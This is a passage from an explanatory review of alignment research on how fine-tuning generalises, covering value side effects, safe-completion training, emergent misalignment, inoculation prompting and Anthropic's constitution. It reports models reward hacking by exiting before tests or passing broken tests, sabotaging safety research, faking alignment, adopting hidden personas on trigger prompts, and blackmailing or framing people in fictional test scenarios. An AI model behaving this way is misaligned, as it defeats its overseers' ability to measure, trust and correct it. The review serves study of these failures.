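Suppose that training a model to avoid moralising raises its adherence to honest feedback from 0.6 to 0.8. The model gained 0.2 of a possible 0.4, so $G$ is 0.5. If adherence had instead fallen to 0.3, the model would have lost half of its original 0.6, and $G$ would be −0.5.

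Training raised the value it targeted, with an average score between 0.26 and 0.42 in each of the eight combinations of model and method. The other values also moved, though less. In Qwen 3 8B with DPO, the trained value gained 0.33 on average, while each of the others moved up or down by an average of 0.18. In the worst case, a value scored −0.79, meaning that training on a different value removed about four-fifths of the model's adherence to it.

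The whole experiment depends on how one model, Qwen3.6 27B, interprets the values, because it labelled the preference pairs, wrote the SFT responses and test situations, and judged the results. If its interpretation of a value was wrong, the training would teach the error and the test would reward it. Arora and colleagues' study has a similar weakness, because the same Mistral model sorted the training pairs and identified values in the results, but they had people check the sorting.

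### Descriptions and activations

Liu and colleagues mainly asked whether anyone could predict these side effects before training. The obvious method, comparing the values' descriptions, barely helped. The researchers converted each description into a vector with a standard text-embedding model, which places texts with similar meanings close together. The rank correlation between how similar two values' descriptions were and how much the values moved together was 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match.

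Comparing a model's internal activations worked better. For each value, the researchers had the starting model write responses that followed the value and responses that opposed it, then found a direction in the activations that separates the two, similar to the moral directions in the previous section. They also tried a version based on how a DPO step would change the activations. The best of these methods reached a correlation of 0.45.

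Similarity between two values is the same in both directions, but a side effect need not be. Training on honesty might reduce tact more than training on tact reduces honesty. Liu and colleagues therefore calculated a ceiling of 0.89 on how well any symmetric measure could match their results. They compared the results with an average of the results and their mirror image. Because that average contains the original results, the ceiling would be about 0.7 even if the two directions were unrelated. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) measured the asymmetry directly, in a separate set of traits. With SFT, the effect of trait A on trait B correlated only weakly with the effect of B on A (0.18). With a reinforcement learning method, the correlation was 0.56.

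With a correlation of 0.45, activations account for only about a fifth of the variation in how the side effects rank, so a developer couldn't rely on them to rule out a bad side effect.

The 0.05 shows only that comparing descriptions by their text embeddings fails, and the descriptions may still be useful. Text embeddings detect a shared subject well but are much worse at detecting which side a text takes. For example, two of the 66 values are to acknowledge uncertainty and to avoid needless hedging. Both descriptions are about confidence, so an embedding might well place them close together, but training on one could easily push a model away from the other. A careful human reader might do better, but Liu and colleagues didn't test that. Their predictions improved substantially when they applied the same kind of embedding to responses that followed or violated each value, so examples of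 behaviour evidently contain information that a 20-word definition leaves out.

Other evidence suggests that the names of values are a weak guide to models' behaviour. In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to choose between pairs of named values, such as privacy and care, then inferred each model's priorities from its choices in 3,000 dilemmas. Each model's two rankings were weakly negatively correlated (−0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude). Both models ranked privacy 14th out of 16 when asked about it by name, but it came first in their dilemma choices. Adding full definitions to the questions barely changed the answers, so the gap probably wasn't due to vague wording.

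Definitions may still help a model keep different values apart when it makes a judgement. Cho and colleagues added definitions to the prompts of open-weight models that had confused moral good with other kinds of "good". With the definitions, 6 of 11 models still confused morality with grammar, and 5 of 19 still confused it with economic value. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered these numbers to 0 and 4.

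Liu and colleagues also tested sets of values, since developers never train on just one. They trained Qwen 3 8B separately on 64 sets of six values. To test each model, they inserted a reply that violated its values into a conversation, as if the model had written it, and then had a user ask to hear more. Models were more likely to return to their values when the values in the set had similar activations (a correlation of 0.43). The correlation with how similar the values' descriptions were was 0.12, which is indistinguishable from chance. A set of values with consistent descriptions can therefore still produce a model that is easier to mislead.

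### Why do different models show the same side effects?

The side effects followed much the same pattern in all four starting models. Correlations between models trained with the same method ranged from 0.87 to 0.94, while correlations between DPO and SFT were only 0.58 to 0.69, even within one model. So the best way to predict what a dataset will do to one model is to train a different model on it, which works much better than comparing activations. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* reaches the same conclusion.

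This agreement may come from the shared training data or from fine-tuning itself, rather than from a shared understanding of how values relate. All four models trained on the same 4,000 pairs or 5,000 responses per value, so any accidental pattern in those examples would affect them all. Fine-tuning may also have effects that don't depend on the value. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* estimated the effect of training on no particular value, and this estimate alone predicted the side effects of SFT with a correlation of 0.58. For instance, if almost any fine-tuning makes a model more direct and less cautious, every model will show those changes, even when the trained value has no connection to directness or caution.

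Similar doubts apply to the 0.84 correlation between the models' internal maps of the 66 values, because overlapping pretraining text could explain it. Liu and colleagues also used instructions written by Gemini 3.7 Flash to draw out each value in every model. None of the models had more than 32 billion weights, so the maps of the largest current models could look different.

### Grouping values by what training does

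If descriptions don't predict side effects, categories based on descriptions may group together values that have quite different effects when trained on. Liu and colleagues tested this on two existing taxonomies.

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) derived its value categories from 308,210 real conversations between Claude and users. Claude identified the values it had expressed in them, which produced 3,307 short labels such as "patient autonomy" and "historical accuracy". A clustering algorithm grouped labels with similar text into 266 clusters, then 26, then five: practical, epistemic, social, protective and personal. Chiu and colleagues instead drew 16 classes, such as truthfulness, care and privacy, from OpenAI's and Anthropic's published principles and from theories of human values. A single principle could fall under several classes. For example, OpenAI's rule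 against lying went under truthfulness, privacy, communication and protection.

Liu and colleagues made a third taxonomy, ValueMap, by taking the 266 clusters from *Values in the Wild* and grouping them by their activations in Olmo 3.1 32B. They chose to have four groups:

- **Attunement:** supporting the user's relationships and emotional growth.
- **Rigor:** careful reasoning, objectivity and doing the task well.
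- **Stewardship:** the long-term welfare of society and of people outside the conversation.
- **Integrity:** professional norms, intellectual honesty and seeking the truth.

They then checked whether training models on different values from the same group had similar side effects. Their score is how many standard deviations better a grouping does than random groups of the same sizes.

| Taxonomy | Basis for grouping | Top-level groups | Score |
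|---|---|---|---|
| ValueMap | Activations | 4 | 2.61 |
| Chiu and colleagues | Developers' principles and theories of human values | 16 | 1.62 |
| Huang and colleagues | Similarity of text | 5 | 0.95 |

ValueMap predicted the effects of training best overall, and also in models other than the one that produced it. The comparison is a little unfair to the other two lists, because they were made for different purposes. Huang and colleagues wanted to describe which values Claude expresses, and Chiu and colleagues wanted early warning of risky behaviour. Still, both lists predict the effects of training only moderately well, which matters if a developer uses either one to decide which values to train together.

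ValueMap's four groups aren't natural kinds either. When Liu and colleagues repeated the procedure with Qwen 3 8B, the two models' maps of the 266 values were very similar, with a correlation of 0.82, but the groups scored only 0.24 on a scale where 1 means identical groups and 0 means no more overlap than chance. The rigor group reappeared, but some of the others split up and recombined. This can happen when values are spread fairly evenly across a map. The algorithm still has to divide them, so a small shift in the map can move many values into a different group.

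## What changes when the same behaviour is put in a different category?

Researchers can find out how much a category matters by keeping the behaviour the same and changing only how the developer classifies or describes it. This is more direct than comparing the descriptions of two values, which reveals little about how training on one will affect the other.

### Grading the answer instead of the request

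OpenAI used to train its chatbots to sort requests into those to answer fully and those to refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a problem with this approach using two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material remotely. One read like an engineering specification, and OpenAI's o3 model answered it in full. The other began "Tell me how to", and o3 refused. The answer would have been equally dangerous both times, but o3's training had focused on what the user seemed to want.

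Their new method, safe completion, grades the answer. During reinforcement learning, each response gets the reward

$$r = h \cdot s$$

where $s$ is its safety under a written policy, from 0 for a severe violation to 1 for full compliance, and $h$ is its helpfulness, also from 0 to 1. A response can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and suggesting a safer alternative.

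The reward is the helpfulness score multiplied by the safety score. In an invented example, full instructions score 1 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, and a bare refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, so both get a reward of 0.1. A general explanation that leaves out the dangerous details might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6. An answer with a safety score of 0 gets no reward however helpful it is, whereas averaging the scores would give it up to 0.5.

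OpenAI also changed the policy behind the safety score. The test for illicit behaviour used to be whether the user wanted instructions for wrongdoing, and is now whether the answer would make wrongdoing materially easier. A user who states a harmful intention still gets a refusal.

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini. The versions had the same architecture, pretraining data and amount of safety training, and differed only in the kind of safety training. The researchers then gave both versions about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, and another model graded the answers.

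The safe-completion version was safer than the refusal version on dual-use requests, which could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose, and about as safe on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. Among safe answers, helpfulness rose slightly for harmless and dual-use requests, and by more than a point on a four-point scale for malicious ones. Part of that last gain is built into the grading scale, because a bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal with safety advice scores 2.

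GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with safe completions, was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones. Its unsafe answers were also milder. On a set of biology prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers could cause moderate or serious harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so the controlled pair is better evidence about the training method.

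People who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy also compared the models, on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour.

| | Refusal version | Safe-completion version | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Judged more helpful than the paired model's answer | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The controlled comparison still changed several things about the categories at once. The new ones apply to answers instead of requests, have more than two levels, and count helpfulness alongside safety. Yuan and colleagues didn't test these changes separately, so the improvement might come mostly from one of them.

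### The same insecure code, written for a class

Safe completions changed which answers the training rewarded. In another experiment from 2025, the answers stayed exactly the same.

Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code, without mentioning the security holes. The model then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to programming, for example by praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. They trained another model on the same insecure code but rewrote the users' messages to request it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. That model did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did one trained on secure code.

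*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the insecure-code training on GPT-4o and found that misalignment rose by 13.4 percentage points on a general alignment test and 23.1 points on a test of deception. But only 2 of 12 open-weight models showed the effect consistently, and both were very large.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on the teaching version. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard test questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the researchers added a note saying that the user was preparing materials for a class and had a legitimate purpose. Asked about gender roles with the note, it replied that women belong in the kitchen. A model trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with or without the note. GPT-4o trained on the teaching version gave only 0.3% misaligned answers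 even with the note.

The teaching request removes most, but not all, of the effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites another study in which models trained on the teaching version were significantly more misaligned than the original model, even on ordinary questions.

The two datasets contained the same insecure code and differed only in the users' messages. An ordinary image classifier never receives a category's name, but a language model receives the user's reason for wanting the code and has learned from pretraining what such reasons imply. Someone who secretly puts security holes in another person's program is probably careless or malicious, while someone who writes the same program for a security class is helpful. Betley and colleagues suggested that the teaching version was mostly harmless because the user's request explained the code without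 implying bad intentions.

### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

If a stated reason can limit what a model learns, a developer could add one on purpose. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) put a short instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour before each training example, then remove the instruction when they test the model.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these answers alone picked up both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the resulting model answered new questions in English, though often still in capitals. Both models were trained on the same answers, none of which was in English.

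Tan and colleagues think this works because the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of answering a maths problem in Spanish. The loss on a Spanish answer is $-\log 0.01$, or 4.6, so training pushes hard towards Spanish. If the instruction raises the chance to 95%, the loss is only 0.05, which leaves little for training to change. (The numbers are invented, and the choice of language is simplified to a single step.) Consistent with this explanation, *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites a finding that instructions which bring out the unwanted behaviour more strongly also tend to work better as inoculation.

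The same method greatly reduced emergent misalignment. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When the instruction was removed after training, the model still wrote insecure code but rarely gave misaligned answers on other subjects. The instruction also worked for training on examples of cheating at tasks. Training on statements of odd but harmless tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, had also caused some misalignment, and the instruction reduced that too.

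The instruction's effect depends on its meaning. An instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the code reduced misalignment. A very similar one that didn't mention the errors did not reduce it, and neither did a meaningless string of characters.

In another experiment, Tan and colleagues first taught a small Qwen model to speak German when told "You are Alice" and Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then fine-tuned it on German answers with the instruction "You are Alice", and it still spoke Spanish as Bob. When they skipped the first stage, the model spoke German as Bob too. The instruction kept German from spreading to Bob only if the model had already learned to speak German as Alice. A similar test with Spanish and capital letters gave weaker results for one of the two names.

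### Permission to cheat

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested inoculation in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts at a task. They studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what the task's designers wanted. For example, a program can pass its tests by exiting before they run. Models that learned such tricks also became more likely to sabotage safety research and to pretend to be aligned. When the training prompt described reward hacking as acceptable, the models still cheated but didn't become misaligned in other ways.

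Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found the same pattern in Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so it had to cheat to pass. Models that learned to cheat without inoculation became more misaligned, but models whose prompt said that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour were about as well behaved as models that had never learned to cheat.

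The result isn't universal. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, saw no clear benefit from several inoculation prompts on Olmo 7B. Misalignment on two of their tests was highest with inoculation prompts, and prompts that encouraged cheating also made the model learn to cheat sooner. They ran each prompt only once, on a small model in which cheating didn't consistently cause misalignment anyway, so this is weak evidence against the method.

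Jose and Stastny also tested whether a model could learn the permission beforehand instead of reading it during training. They trained Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model came to describe reward hacking favourably and defended this view when challenged. But after learning to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. On a scale from 0 to 1, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

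The same technique could create a new association. After reading documents that linked reward hacking with judging acts by their consequences, a model that learned to reward hack also judged acts this way more often when answering ethical questions. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can add a link between two traits more easily than they can remove one learned in pretraining. They tested only one model, and a larger or better set of documents might have removed the link.

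### When the behaviour comes back

Inoculation makes a behaviour less common by default, but the model can still produce it. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with a dataset that gives a model the persona of Adolf Hitler when a prompt asks for a particular answer format. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time in that format. They then trained it with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In most training runs, the persona almost disappeared when they left the instruction out. With the instruction, it appeared nearly 100% of the time.

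More surprisingly, the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers. Results varied widely between training runs, and training with a different inoculation instruction produced a persona that returned only in response to very similar wording.

These triggers were weaker when the model trained on answers it had written itself, which is closer to how reinforcement learning works. In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction telling it to answer wrongly. When they repeated that instruction in later tests, 11.6% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if it had trained on its own wrong answers, compared with 21.6% if another model had written them. The model trained on its own answers gave no misaligned answers when the instruction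 asked for correct answers instead.

A language model evidently responds to these descriptions, but not always as a person would. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word to mark unsafe training examples. Prompts that negated the training prompt or replaced the invented word with English synonyms often still produced misaligned behaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts were more likely to bring back a behaviour if they put the model in an internal state similar to its state during training. Similarity in wording or meaning was a worse predictor. Liu and colleagues likewise found that activations predicted the side effects of training on a value better than text did.

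Developers may be able to reduce the problem. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tested a variant called stratified inoculation, using several kinds of prompt that didn't ask for the unwanted behaviour. The behaviour was less common than with ordinary inoculation in all 36 comparisons, and the difference was clear in 33.

### Explained values or clear rules?

Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to good behaviour in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*. They write that training Claude on even a narrow behaviour often changes its broader understanding of what it is. Their example is a rule that Claude must always recommend professional help when someone discusses an emotional subject. If Claude has to follow the rule even when this doesn't help the person, it might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the user, and apply that lesson elsewhere.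 The same recommendation could count as care or as self-protection, depending on the reason for it.

They therefore prefer to explain values and let Claude use its judgement, with a small number of well-understood rules. They compare Claude to an experienced professional whom an employer would trust to handle situations that no checklist covers.

The constitution also argues that clear rules make a model's behaviour easier to predict and violations easier to spot. Rules don't depend on the model's good sense, and they make it harder for users to talk a model into bad behaviour. Askell and colleagues think rules make most sense where mistakes would be very serious, and they keep a few absolute prohibitions for such cases. Auditors can easily check whether a reply recommends a therapist, but they might disagree about whether it shows good judgement. According to the University of Oxford's *Professor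 Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, many parts of the document offer broad principles instead of clear-cut rules, although its examples and ranked priorities give concrete guidance.

How well a rule resists manipulation depends on what the rule is about. OpenAI's older models had a fairly clear rule about which requests to refuse, and a user could get around it by rewording the request. A rule about the content of the answer would be harder to get around this way.

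The most direct evidence for teaching reasons comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a colleague for a crime, and it did so 22% of the time. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 responses that avoided the unethical act in similar situations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the responses also discussed the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%.

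A smaller dataset, in which users faced the dilemmas and Claude advised them, lowered the rate to about 1%. The most important part of building it was a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution better. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

These experiments support giving reasons, but they don't show that values work better than rules. The instruction that produced the best responses in the first experiment told the model to work within established rules and norms and leave final decisions to humans. Much of what the model learned may have been to respect rules, with good explanations of why. A fairer test would compare an explained value with an equally well-explained rule, using responses of the same quality.

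Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. This lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the benefits of training on constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Jose and Stastny's documents changed what their model said about reward hacking but didn't stop cheating from leading to other misbehaviour. The results are compatible because Anthropic's later training rewarded harmless behaviour, while Jose and Stastny's rewarded cheating. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when training encourages it.
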